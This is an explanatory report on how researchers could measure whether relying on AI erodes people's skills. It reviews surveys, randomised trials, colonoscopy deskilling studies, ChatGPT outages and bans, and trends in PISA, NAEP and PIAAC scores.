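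Surveying people only once can't show what causes what, however good the questions are. Suppose a survey in 2026 finds that heavy AI users average 60 points on a reasoning test and light users 80. Both groups may have scored 80 in 2022, with the heavy users declining since, or the heavy users may have scored 60 all along and taken up AI because they found reasoning a chore. The 2026 results would be the same either way. Gerlich, quoted in PsyPost's *AI tools may weaken critical thinking skills by encouraging cognitive offloading* (2025), said that his study shows correlations, not direct causation.

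Something else, such as education, might also drive both AI use and critical thinking. Gerlich's more educated participants used AI less and rated their critical thinking higher. But based on his published correlations, controlling for education would only weaken the link from −0.49 to about −0.42, so education alone doesn't explain it. Nearly half of the participants had doctorates, so the sample is also a poor guide to the British public.

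### A better-built survey of students

Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) prepared their questions more carefully in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*. They adapted established scales of trust, AI use and study habits, tested the questions on 67 students, and added checks for inattention. They then surveyed 299 science and engineering students in North America in spring 2025.

Students who used AI more reported weaker habits of reflection, critical thinking and wanting to understand. The link was strongest for reflection (−0.66), followed by critical thinking (−0.41) and wanting to understand (−0.21). A student whose AI use was one standard deviation above average, higher than about five in six students, would be expected to score 0.66 standard deviations below average on reflection.

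The paper's subtitle refers to AI's "impacts", but the researchers state that they report associations, not causation. Students who dislike puzzling over coursework have more reason to give it to AI, and may have disliked it before ChatGPT existed. Some of the scales are also hard to tell apart. Trust in AI and reflection scored 0.84 on a check where a value above 0.9 means that two scales hardly differ, so the reflection score may partly measure the same attitude as the trust score. Like Gerlich's study, this one measures what people report about their thinking. Asking the same students again every year, as the researchers recommend, would be more informative, and testing them would be better still.

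### What people don't report

Survey answers depend on how people interpret the question. Gerlich's question about AI use gave recommendation algorithms as an example, so someone who lets a streaming service choose their films could truthfully report using AI all the time. Answers also depend on memory, and people probably remember an afternoon spent with a chatbot on a difficult contract better than twenty quick questions.

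Some people would rather not admit to using AI. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed and observed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. One, a German lawyer, worried that people would take her AI use for laziness. *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy*, a SmartBrief business column, cites a study in which nearly half of American workers used AI tools without telling their employer, though this second-hand figure is weak evidence. Pressure can also lead people to overstate their use. Gallup found that employees whose managers support AI are nearly twice as likely to use it frequently, but some of them may be giving the answer they think their employer wants.

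People can't report AI use that they don't notice. An email program may suggest a reply, a search engine may write the summary at the top of the page, and an employer's software may rank job applicants before anyone opens a file. One in five employees told Gallup that they didn't know whether their organisation had integrated AI. Surveys therefore miss some of the most complete delegation, such as when a manager doesn't know that software has already discarded half of the applicants.

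Asking people whether they feel empowered, as Krueger suggested, is also an imperfect measure, because feeling more capable may not translate into lasting ability, as Beacock and colleagues warn. Most of the people they studied felt that AI had made them more capable. One business owner credited her chatbot with raising her from 60% of her potential to over 80%, even though it had failed to produce a promised presentation hours before she was due to meet investors. Others had doubts, including a man who stopped himself from asking a chatbot to do a simple sum because he was afraid of "getting dumb".

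### Linking answers to logs

One partial remedy is to ask people for their opinions but take the facts about their use from logs, so that nobody has to remember or admit how often they handed an AI a whole task. Anthropic did this in a survey of Claude users that began in April 2026. It sampled up to 20 sessions per person from the following weeks and dropped anyone with fewer than five, which left about 9,700 people.

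About 68% of these users said they learn more with AI, and those who delegated most were about as likely to say so as the rest. The heaviest delegators were also more likely to think that AI had raised the market value of their skills. The logs can correct people's reports of how they use AI, but not these reports of its effects. Anthropic concedes that people were assessing themselves and that the results don't rule out a loss of skill.

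Anthropic invited a random sample of Claude users, but people chose whether to answer, so selection remains a problem. Managers made up 23% of respondents, compared with 7% of American employment, and only 12% of respondents were women. Women automated a smaller share of their sessions than men did, by 7.3 percentage points after adjusting for occupation, so the average automated share would have been nearly three points lower if half of the respondents had been women. The logs also leave out anything the same people did in ChatGPT.

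A better design would ask a random sample of the population, including non-users, to share their logs from every AI tool they use. Many would refuse, but researchers would at least know who refused and could compare their survey answers with everyone else's. Researchers would still have to test the heavy delegators without AI to find out whether they are right about how much they are learning.

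## Testing what people can do when the AI is taken away

The direct way to find out whether heavy users of AI are keeping their skills is to have them work without it. These tests can produce three scores. The assisted score measures how well people do with the AI, the withdrawal score measures how well the same people do after losing it, and the control score measures how well similar people do who never had it.

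The loss of skill is the control score minus the withdrawal score. Subtracting the withdrawal score from the assisted score takes just one group of people, but it measures only how much the AI was helping.

Suppose a customs office hires 200 clerks to match imported goods to tariff codes. On their first day they take a test and average 60 out of 100. For the next year, half work with an AI assistant and half by hand. Then everyone takes the test again.

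| Average score | First day | After a year, with AI | After a year, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks who had the assistant | 60 | 90 | 66 |
| Clerks who worked by hand | 60 | – | 72 |

The clerks with the assistant score 90 while they have it and 66 when they lose it. A year of working by hand would have taken them to 72, so their real loss is 6 points. The 24-point fall overstates the loss because they never had the skill to score 90 on their own. If a better assistant raised the assisted score to 96, the fall would grow to 30 points without the clerks getting any worse.

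Comparing the clerks who used AI with their own past doesn't work either. They gained 6 points over the year, so their drift rate, a measure proposed by Di Santi and Florida, is +6. Under Di Santi and Florida's definitions, any rate of zero or above is a sign of amplification, even though the clerks who worked by hand gained 12 points.

In this example, the missing 6 points represent skill the clerks never acquired. People who already have a skill can also lose it through disuse. Most experiments so far have tested learners, and the evidence on experienced people comes mainly from medicine.

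### Ten minutes with a chatbot

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised trials with 1,222 people. Randomly choosing who got the AI should have made the two groups about equally able at the start, so the control group's score is a trustworthy baseline. The first two trials, with 354 and 667 people, used fraction problems. The third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university entrance test.

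The reading trial recruited 201 people online. The AI group answered five questions with GPT-5 in a panel beside the text, then three more without it. The control group answered all eight without AI, but had a panel of general test-taking tips that was also removed before the last three questions, so that both groups lost something. The session lasted about 13 minutes, so nobody had the AI for much more than ten.

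On the last three questions, the control group solved 89% and the AI group 76%, a difference of about 0.4 questions per person. That is 0.42 standard deviations, with a wide uncertainty range of 0.11 to 0.73. The AI group skipped 8% of the questions and the control group 1%, where an answer in under five seconds counted as a skip because nobody could have read the text in that time. Skipping could therefore explain up to about half of the 13-point gap.

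Liu and colleagues excluded 33 people who failed an attention check or a simple question at the start, 19 from the AI group and 14 from the control group. Uneven exclusions can bias a randomised comparison, but here they probably removed slightly more weak or careless people from the AI group, which should have raised its score.

The fraction trials gave similar results, though the increase in skipping in the second trial was not statistically significant. In that trial, people who asked the AI for answers did worse at the end than every other group, including people who used it for hints, and worse than they themselves had done on a test before the AI was available. They chose to use it that way, though, and may have been less motivated from the start.

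People don't forget how to read in ten minutes, so the trials more likely measured a temporary change in how people approach a problem. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes working alone feel harder. They also suggest that people who don't struggle with problems never learn what they are capable of. Because they tested everyone immediately, they don't know whether the effect lasts hours or days, or whether it builds up over months of use. An indicator that tested people as soon as their AI was switched off would have the same weakness, because it couldn't separate lost skill from a reluctance to work alone that might fade within a day.

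### Learners who had the answers

The best-known school experiment took place at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave nearly a thousand students one of three kinds of help with mathematics. Dolan (2026) describes the set-up in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher explained a topic, the students practised, and then they sat an exam without laptops, books or notes. During practice, one group had only textbooks and notes, another had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third had GPT Tutor, which gave step-by-step hints instead of answers.

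Compared with the textbook group, students scored 48% higher in practice with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. In the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the textbook group (about 50 points instead of 60, for example), and the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the textbook group. Judged by practice scores alone, both tools would have seemed very successful.

GPT Base gave the right answer only 51% of the time, and many students copied what it gave them, so some of the harm may have come from practising wrong methods. Current models would get almost all of these problems right. It isn't clear whether that would help students, because they would at least copy correct work, or remove their last reason to check. GPT Tutor gave hints and also had the teachers' correct solutions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the hints from the effect of being accurate.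 It also covered only one subject in one school, and students took the exam straight after practising.

The students who used GPT Base thought they had learned as much as the others. This is more evidence that surveys can't replace tests.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied adults learning a skill for work. The study recruited 52 programmers, most with at least seven years' experience, to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The AI group scored 17 percentage points lower on the quiz, or about two grades, and did not complete the tasks significantly faster.

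The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns. People in three of the patterns scored between 24% and 39%, and people in the other three scored between 65% and 86%. Those who handed the whole task to the AI finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, but were among the lower scorers. The higher scorers included people who asked only about concepts, and people who let the AI write the code and then made sure they understood it. But there were only 26 AI users, about four per pattern. They also chose their own way of working, so those who asked for explanations may have been the ones who would have learned most anyway.

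The quiz covered only one session, and the programmers were told to finish as fast as they could, which probably discouraged them from stopping to learn. In a job, they would use Trio again the next day. Still, the quiz tested finding errors, reading code and understanding concepts, which are the skills needed to supervise AI. It left out writing code because syntax errors are easy to fix with a web search.

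Some evidence suggests that such gaps last. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* describes a study of chess learners in which those who could ask an AI for help whenever they liked learned less. The difference was still there weeks after the training ended. In interviews, learners said they had known that too much help would hold them back but had asked for it anyway in difficult positions.

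### Doctors who go back to working alone

During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancerous. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one such growth. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it for some examinations but not others. The study, reviewed by Zhou (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the change with 648 done without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years' experience, so the fall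 would reflect a loss of skill rather than a failure to learn.

The study's main weakness is that it has no control. It uses the doctors' earlier rate as an estimate of what they would have achieved without AI, but anything else that changed that winter could also have lowered the later rate. The known change in the patients should have raised it slightly, because the share of women fell from 62% to 55% and men have more adenomas. But Zhou points out that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find, and that it isn't clear how the later patients came to be examined without AI. The study also found no significant change in the number of advanced growths per examination.

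*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through about 5,000 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The seven less experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of examinations before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after losing it. The six experienced doctors did so in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last periods.

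The less experienced doctors' rate dropped by about three points between the last two periods, which would suggest that they had lost skill, but they seem to have ended four points above their starting rate. Neither change can be attributed to AI alone, because doctors improve with practice, and these had been doing colonoscopies for about 7 months on average in the first period and 24 in the last. There was no group of trainees who never used AI, so nobody can tell whether these doctors would have improved more without it. Three of the seven did 25 examinations or fewer in the last period.

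The study doesn't rule out a loss among experienced doctors either. Its margin of error for them includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The studies also differed in that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may do worse unaided while they are switching between working with and without AI, and recover once the AI is gone. If so, the timing of a test matters as much here as in the chatbot trials.

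In a study by Okumura and colleagues, doctors' unaided detection rates held up over the three years after AI arrived. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, a Polish study, and treats that result as an early signal.

The Polish result would also affect how researchers measure the benefits of AI. Across 44 randomised trials, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. If using AI on other days had already made some doctors worse at working without it, part of that eight-point difference would come from their decline. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility, but Zhou thinks it is hard to support without a closer look at each trial's design.

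### What brain recordings add

Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab used scalp electrodes to record the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. According to *PAUSE* (2026), people using ChatGPT had the weakest connectivity (how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked), felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. Kosmyna and colleagues called this "cognitive debt".

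Most of these recordings were made while people had the AI, so they show how hard people were working at the time and not what they could do alone. Less effort is to be expected when ChatGPT writes the essay. The evidence about taking the AI away comes from the last session, in which former ChatGPT users remained less engaged when writing without it. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that only 18 participants were left by then. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in a comment on the study, argue for a more conservative reading of its results. Weaker connectivity also doesn't measure performance on a task, and having independent readers mark the unaided essays would be a simpler indicator of skill.

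### When AI guides instead of answering

GPT Tutor did not harm students' exam results, and researchers now have more evidence about AI that supports learning. In AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a Stanford University review from November, Walker, Fesler and colleagues looked for studies that could test cause and effect. Only 52 of the 1,686 papers in their collection met their standard. Most of the others were descriptive or reviewed other work. The search may have missed some good studies, because it drew mainly on one preprint site and a language model did the first round of screening.

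The reviewers conclude that AI is more likely to help students who use it to understand material than students who have it produce their work, though neither use helps consistently. In an experiment that included both uses, Contractor and Reyes had 211 American undergraduates learn an unfamiliar technical subject and write an essay, with or without AI. The AI group knew more about the subject right afterwards and a week later. Students who mainly used AI to draft the essay wrote better essays with it, but they lost that advantage when they later wrote alone. This comparison is exploratory because the students chose how to use the AI.

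Withholding answers doesn't always help. Cao and colleagues gave 199 American college students feedback from GPT-5, either as an immediate answer with an explanation or as encouragement and hints before the answer. The students who got the answer immediately did better on the later test, although those who got hints felt more independent. Once students have attempted a question, an explained answer may teach them more than a hint. GPT-5 also wrote the hints in this study, whereas the hints in GPT Tutor came from teachers.

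A smaller study in the review shows how easy it is to do the wrong subtraction. Gardella and colleagues had 22 programming students work with either GitHub Copilot or a human partner, then repeat the tasks alone about a week later. Scores fell more after Copilot, but Copilot had also raised them more to begin with, so one would expect a bigger fall even if both groups had learned the same amount.

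Walker and colleagues found no evidence on whether gains or losses last, because most of the follow-up tests they describe came three days to a week later. Only six of the 32 studies new to the November review took place in American schools. Other reviews have rated AI in education more favorably, but a new review describes several of them as fatally flawed, according to *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* (Sawchuk, 2026).

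### Outages and bans

Sometimes people lose access to AI without a researcher taking it away, as when a service breaks down for an afternoon or a government blocks it. Economists call such events natural experiments because users don't control who loses the tool or when. Researchers can use an outage to measure how well people do their real work without AI when they don't know they are being tested.

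In spring 2023, a dispute with Italy's data protection authority made ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the GitHub activity of programmers in Italy with that of programmers elsewhere in Europe. An early version of their paper, covering about 8,000 programmers, reported that Italian output roughly halved in the first two working days and then recovered. A later version, covering over 36,000, found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. Because the results changed so much with a larger sample and different measures, neither version is strong evidence alone. Many Italians also got around the ban, which makes the effect of losing ChatGPT look smaller than it was.

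Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that share trading fell during ChatGPT outages, which suggests that some investors relied on the chatbot.

These studies estimate how much AI currently helps people, which was 24 points in the customs example. They don't measure lost skill, because nobody knows how the same investors or programmers would have done that day if ChatGPT had never existed. Output can also fall because people wait for the AI to come back. If the customs clerks put off their hardest shipments until the assistant returned, they might look more accurate during the outage. To measure lost skill, researchers would need to compare former heavy users with non-users on the same shipments, and check older records to confirm that the two groups were equally accurate before the assistant arrived.

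Studying what changes when AI arrives can be more informative than testing people after it is taken away. Rismanchian and colleagues analysed 3.2 million interactions with an online mathematics tutor over ten years. Some problems were text that a student could paste into a chatbot, while others relied on graphs that were harder to enter. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time practising the text problems than the graph problems. They also did worse on text problems, relative to graph problems, in later supervised tests. A general decline in students' ability or effort wouldn't explain the difference, since the same platform supplied both kinds of problem.

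This design uses skills that AI can't easily take over as the comparison, so it doesn't need a group of people who avoid AI. It works only while such skills exist. Chatbots can now read a photograph of a graph, so this particular comparison will become less useful every year.

### Why the dependency ratio can't replace a test

Some researchers want to measure dependence without taking the AI away. Di Santi and Florida's dependency ratio divides the quality of the AI's work alone by the quality of the work that the person and the AI do together. If the customs assistant alone scores 81 and the clerks score 90 with it, the ratio is 81/90, or 0.9. They suggest reading a ratio below 0.5 as human-dominant, 0.5 to 0.8 as balanced and 0.8 to 1 as AI-dominated, but describe these thresholds as rules of thumb.

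The ratio exceeds 1 when people do worse with the AI than the AI does alone. If a new assistant scored 95 alone and the clerks overruled enough of its correct answers to lower the joint score to 90, the ratio would be 1.06. Di Santi and Florida interpret this as poor integration rather than extreme dependence. It may be common, because research they cite shows that people and AI together often fail to beat the better of the two.

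A clerk who ignores the assistant completely can also score above 1. Her "joint" score is just her own, say 72, so her ratio is the assistant's 81 divided by 72, or 1.13. She would appear more dependent than colleagues who accept everything it suggests, whose ratio would be exactly 1.

The ratio also can't detect lost skill, because the formula doesn't include the person's unaided score. If the clerks scored 90 with the assistant, the ratio would be 0.90 whether they scored 72, 66 or 20 without it. The ratio can also rise even if the clerks haven't changed. If the assistant improved to 92 alone and 96 with the clerks, the ratio would rise from 0.90 to 0.96.

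Di Santi and Florida propose reading the ratio alongside the drift rate and an "amplification index", because the ratio isn't enough on its own. The index is the joint score minus the better of the two solo scores, divided by that better score. In this example the index is (90 − 81)/81, or 11%. It would stay at 11% even if the clerks' own score fell from 72 to 20, because the assistant is better than they are in both cases. As AI overtakes people at more tasks, only the drift rate will still reflect changes in their skills, and it has to come from tests without AI.

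### What a national version would need

Experiments can show that AI reduces a skill under certain conditions, but not how much of that skill a country has lost. Measuring that loss would take a random sample of the population. The people in the trials so far were online workers paid by the session, volunteers, or students at particular schools and universities. Sampling from registers of residents or addresses would reach people who never sign up for studies, including those who don't use AI.

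The sample would also have to be large, because a yearly change is likely to be small. If test scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, researchers need about 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two groups, and about 6,300 in each to detect a 1-point difference. Experiments with 52 programmers or 13 doctors can detect only large effects.

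Researchers would also have to repeat the test, ideally every year with the same people and new questions, so that nobody improves by remembering old ones. The trials by Liu and colleagues suggest two further precautions. Researchers should record skipped questions separately from wrong answers and pay people for correct ones, so that they don't mistake a loss of patience for a loss of skill. Some people should also take a second test after a few weeks of practice without AI. If their scores recover quickly, they were only rusty, which matters much less than losing a skill that would take years to rebuild.

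The hardest part is finding a group with little exposure to AI. People who avoid it tend to be different to begin with, so researchers should compare how much each group's scores change rather than the scores themselves. If heavy users fall from 70 to 66 while light users fall from 62 to 61, the estimated loss from AI use is 3 points. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful if, for example, the light users are older. Random assignment would give more convincing evidence. A government introducing an AI tool in schools or tax offices could randomly choose which ones get it first, then test people in all of them before the rest receive it. It would have to do this soon, while some places still have little exposure to AI.

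The test also has to cover skills that still matter. People need some of these when the AI is unavailable, like spotting a growth on a screen, and others to notice its mistakes, like reading code. Liu and colleagues add skills that other skills depend on. A calculator can do fractions, but a child who doesn't understand them will struggle with algebra.

Much of this already exists for some professions. The Norwegian study took its data from Gastronet, a national register that records what doctors find in routine colonoscopies. If each doctor did some examinations without AI, such a register could track unaided performance by adding just one box to its form to record whether the AI was on. For general skills such as reading and mathematics, the closest equivalents are large assessments such as PISA, which test random samples in repeated rounds but were not designed to compare people by how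 much they use AI.

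## Using large skill assessments to look for a decline

The largest regular tests of unaided performance are much older than chatbots. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs two of them. Its Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. Its survey of adult skills, known as PIAAC, tests people aged 16 to 65 in their homes on literacy, numeracy and problem-solving. In the United States, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests pupils in grades 4, 8 and 12 (mostly aged 9, 13 and 17).

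People sit these tests without AI, so the scores measure what they can do alone, not how much they use AI. If every pupil in a country began using chatbots daily and learned as much as before, the country's scores would stay the same. Scores have fallen in many countries, but some of the declines began years before ChatGPT existed.

### Putting different years on one scale

All three programmes test samples. PISA usually draws at least 150 schools per country at random, then a few dozen 15-year-olds in each. More than 760,000 pupils took part in 2025 (OECD, 2026). The sample leaves out teenagers who have left school, which affects the results considerably. The OECD reports that 20% of 15-year-olds in its member countries are low performers in all three subjects, up from 16% in 2022. In *Insights and Interpretations*, its education director, Andreas Schleicher (2026), includes the 15-year-olds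 PISA doesn't cover and gives 29%, up from 25%.

Each pupil answers only some of the questions, as the Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2025* explains, and a statistical model estimates the scores. The model gives every person an ability and every question a difficulty, both on the same scale. In the simplest version,

**chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))**

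Someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and someone whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance. A pupil who gets half of a hard set right therefore scores higher than one who gets half of an easy set right.

To compare years, testers reuse some questions they have kept secret. Suppose 60% of average pupils could read a bus timetable correctly in 2022, and 55% could in 2025. By the formula, average ability was 0.41 units above the question's difficulty in 2022 and 0.20 units above it in 2025, a fall of about 0.2. But this assumes the question is still as hard as it was. If fewer pupils have ever seen a printed timetable, the question has become harder, and the fall may not reflect any decline in reading.

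Measurement invariance means that a test measures the same skill in the same way across groups and years. Testers check for it by looking for questions that have become harder or easier relative to the other shared questions. They can stop using such a question as a link, or estimate a separate difficulty for it in the affected country. This works if only a few questions drift. If all the shared questions became harder together, the model's estimates of ability would fall.

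The background questions need to stay comparable too. The OECD's *Foreword* to the PISA 2025 results calls it the biggest surprise that pupils from wealthy families fell furthest behind. In reading, advantaged pupils lost 20 points between 2022 and 2025, while disadvantaged pupils lost 4. Pedro (2026), in *One of the most striking conclusions from PISA 2025 may be wrong!*, reports an analysis by Marc Colomer and colleagues that attributes much of this pattern to a change in measurement. PISA ranks families partly by their possessions, and it measured possessions quite differently in 2025. If the new measure moved some weaker readers into the advantaged group, that group's average would fall even if everyone read as well as before, and the drop could be mistaken for an effect of richer pupils taking up AI sooner.

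### How large a change has to be

A change between two rounds has three sources of random error. Each round's average depends on which pupils the testers happened to draw, and the link between the rounds depends on which questions they happened to reuse. The errors combine like this:

**standard error of a change = √(first sampling error² + second sampling error² + linking error²)**

American 15-year-olds averaged 497 in reading in 2015 and 505 in 2018. The OECD's sampling errors were 3.4 and 3.6 points, and its linking error for reading between those rounds was 3.9. The standard error of the change is √(3.4² + 3.6² + 3.9²), or 6.3 points. The 95% margin is about twice that, so the measured 8-point gain is compatible with a true change anywhere from a 4-point fall to a 20-point gain.

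Testing more pupils reduces only the sampling errors. For the OECD average, which covers dozens of countries, each sampling error was only about half a point, but the standard error of the change was still about 4 points because of the linking error. (It was unusually large that time, partly because PISA had redesigned its reading test.)

The average science score across 35 OECD countries fell by 3 points between 2022 and 2025, which the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* classes as not significant. The standard error of that change must therefore have been at least about 1.5 points. Reading fell by 14 points, which would be significant even with a standard error three times that size.

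The formula leaves out bias. Too few American schools responded in 2025, and Chalkbeat's *U.S. moves up in PISA test score rankings* (2026) quotes the OECD's warning that it can't rule out bias in the American results or determine its direction. Reading was also a minor subject in 2025. According to the OECD's *What is PISA?*, each round tests one subject in detail, and reading was last the main subject in 2018.

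The OECD often treats 20 points as roughly a year's learning at around age 15, but it advises against using one rate everywhere. The estimates for reading range from 11 points a year in Serbia to 34 in Scotland. The estimate for the United States is 12, so the 14-point fall in American reading scores since 2022 could equal about eight months of learning at the general rate or 14 months at the American one.

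### What the scores show

| Test | Latest round | Latest change | Change before that |
|---|---|---|---|
| PISA reading, OECD average | 2025 | −14 since 2022 | −10, 2018 to 2022 |
| PISA mathematics, OECD average | 2025 | −9 since 2022 | −15, 2018 to 2022 |
| PISA science, OECD average | 2025 | −3 since 2022 (not significant) | about −4, 2015 to 2022 |
| NAEP reading, grades 4 and 8 | Early 2024 | −2 in each since 2022 | −3 in each, 2019 to 2022 |
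| NAEP mathematics, grade 4 | Early 2024 | +2 since 2022 | −5, 2019 to 2022 |
| NAEP mathematics, grade 8 | Early 2024 | No significant change since 2022 | −8, 2019 to 2022 |
| PIAAC literacy, US adults | 2022–23 | About −12 since 2017 | Little change, 2012 to 2017 |

A 2-point change on NAEP is bigger than a 2-point change on PISA, because PISA scores are much more spread out than NAEP scores.

The PISA 2025 results, which the OECD published on 8 September 2026, had the lowest averages it has recorded in all three subjects. *Teen reading slumps to worst this century* (Thomas, 2026) gives an average reading score of 501 in 2012 and 466 in 2025. Mathematics scores stayed close to their 2003 level until 2018 and then dropped sharply. The 2018 to 2022 figures in the table are from CareersNews' *How did student performance in mathematics, reading and science change*.

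In PIAAC's second cycle, adult literacy had clearly improved over the previous decade only in Finland and Denmark, and had stagnated or declined in most other countries. The Pulse of NH's *US students' reading scores take a dive, new data shows* (2026) sets the new PISA scores beside the latest available NAEP results, from 2024. Twelfth-graders who took NAEP in early 2024 scored 3 points lower in both reading and mathematics than twelfth-graders did in 2019.

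### Falls that came too early to blame on chatbots

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By then nearly all the PISA 2022 testing was over, and PIAAC interviews were under way. Those interviews ended in 2023, too soon for chatbots to have had much effect on the literacy of a whole adult population. The fall in American adult literacy therefore needs another explanation, as does every PISA decline up to 2022. Between 2015 and 2025, OECD countries lost 28 points in reading, about half of them by 2022, and 22 points in mathematics, 13 of them by 2022.

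Chatbots might have had a small effect on the NAEP results of early 2024. According to Digital Watch's *AI use among students surges as chatbots reshape schoolwork*, 13% of American teenagers reported using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023 and 26% in 2024. PISA 2025 is the only one of these tests given after regular use became common. In the latest survey that Digital Watch describes, 44% of American teenagers used AI for some schoolwork.

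One way to look for an AI effect is to check whether scores started falling faster. PISA reading scores fell by 10 points in the four years to 2022, or 2.5 a year. At that rate they would have fallen another 7.5 points by 2025, but they fell 14, or 6.5 more. Mathematics scores had been falling by almost 4 points a year, so they would have fallen about 11 points by 2025 at the same rate, but they fell 9.

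These comparisons are fragile because they use the 2022 score twice, as the end of one period and the start of the next. If the 2022 reading average was 2 points too high by chance, reading really fell 12 points in each period, and the extra loss shrinks from 6.5 points to 3. The earlier period also includes the pandemic, so it is a poor guide to what would have happened without chatbots. At most, this is a hint that something made reading worse after 2022 without doing the same to mathematics.

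### Rival explanations

The length of pandemic school closures doesn't predict how scores changed afterwards. Sweden kept its schools open in spring 2020, and its reading score fell by 21 points between 2022 and 2025. Costa Rica closed its schools for around 20 weeks and had no significant change. Absences since then may matter more. The OECD reports that the share of fourth-graders absent at least once every other week rose from 10.7% in 2019 to 14.8% in 2023. But the pandemic can't explain the start of the decline, which the OECD dates to before 2020 in many countries.

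Smartphones and changing reading habits fit the dates better, since reading scores peaked around 2012. They also fit the pattern of results, with the steepest falls on questions about long texts, while pupils held up best, at least until 2022, at finding a single piece of information. Education Week's *Reading Ability Craters on PISA International Exam* (2026) reports that Schleicher suspects less reading for pleasure and more skimming of social media, though he says the OECD "cannot say for sure".

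Migration could lower an average by changing the mix of pupils, even if no pupil reads worse than a similar pupil did before, but the effect would usually be small. If pupils still learning the language of the test score 40 points below the rest, and their share rises from 10% to 15%, the average falls by 2 points. The OECD found that changes in the mix of pupils don't explain the overall decline.

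PISA would be least useful as an indicator if its scores were falling because pupils had stopped trying. The scores would then be poor evidence of how well pupils read. The test doesn't count towards their grades, and in most countries they reported making less effort in 2025 than in 2018 or 2022. The share of "hasty readers", who answer simple warm-up statements quickly and wrongly, rose from almost 7% in 2018 to 11% in 2025.

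Other evidence goes against this. Pupils take the subjects in random order, and in the OECD's *Trends in reading scores over three PISA cycles*, the fall in reading was usually no smaller among those who took reading first, while they were fresh. Pupils were also slightly less likely than in earlier rounds to give the same answer to every item in a set of contradictory statements, a common sign of not paying attention. Lower effort probably explains some of the fall in reading, but a general loss of interest in the test should have lowered science scores too, and those held nearly steady in the same test sessions.

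Part of the difficulty is that lower effort may be an effect of AI use as well as a source of error in test scores. The chatbot trials found that people who have just lost access to an AI may give up sooner on a problem. A pupil who expects instant answers and rushes through a long text might lack patience, skill or both, and researchers can't tell which from a wrong answer on PISA.

### What would point to AI

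Evidence for an AI effect would have to come from comparing groups that use AI to different degrees, and age groups are the easiest to compare. NAEP reading scores fell by 2 points in both grade 4 and grade 8 between 2022 and 2024. OpenAI doesn't allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT, and although some surely do, nine-year-olds must use it much less than 13-year-olds. If chatbots were behind the fall, it should have been larger in grade 8. If scores fall more in grade 8 than in grade 4 in later rounds, that would be better evidence of an AI effect than another similar fall in both.

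Comparing subjects is harder. Chatbots can do science homework as easily as essays, so if handing over homework caused a general loss of skill, science scores should have fallen along with reading scores. But the effect could be narrower, because pupils who read AI summaries instead of whole chapters would lose practice with long texts. Their scores would then look much like those of pupils who had spent their reading time on social media.

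The best opportunity is to compare countries. Reading scores fell by 45 points in Latvia between 2022 and 2025, by 12 in Estonia and by 8 in Lithuania. Young people in all three can use the same chatbots, so availability can't explain the difference, but the amount of use might. Researchers could take the share of pupils in each country who used AI heavily in 2025, treat the 2022 share as zero, and test whether score trends changed more sharply in countries with more use.

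Suppose reading scores fell by 6 points between 2018 and 2022 both in countries that use AI heavily and in countries that use it lightly, and then fell by 16 points in the first group and 9 in the second. The decline grew by 10 points in the first group and 3 in the second, leaving a difference of 7 points that AI might explain. The linking error mostly cancels out in this comparison because every country takes the same shared questions. The OECD has already done similar calculations for other possible causes, though they don't prove causation. Reading fell more in countries where fewer pupils now call themselves curious about many things (a correlation of 0.54) and where more pupils reported threats from other pupils (−0.63).

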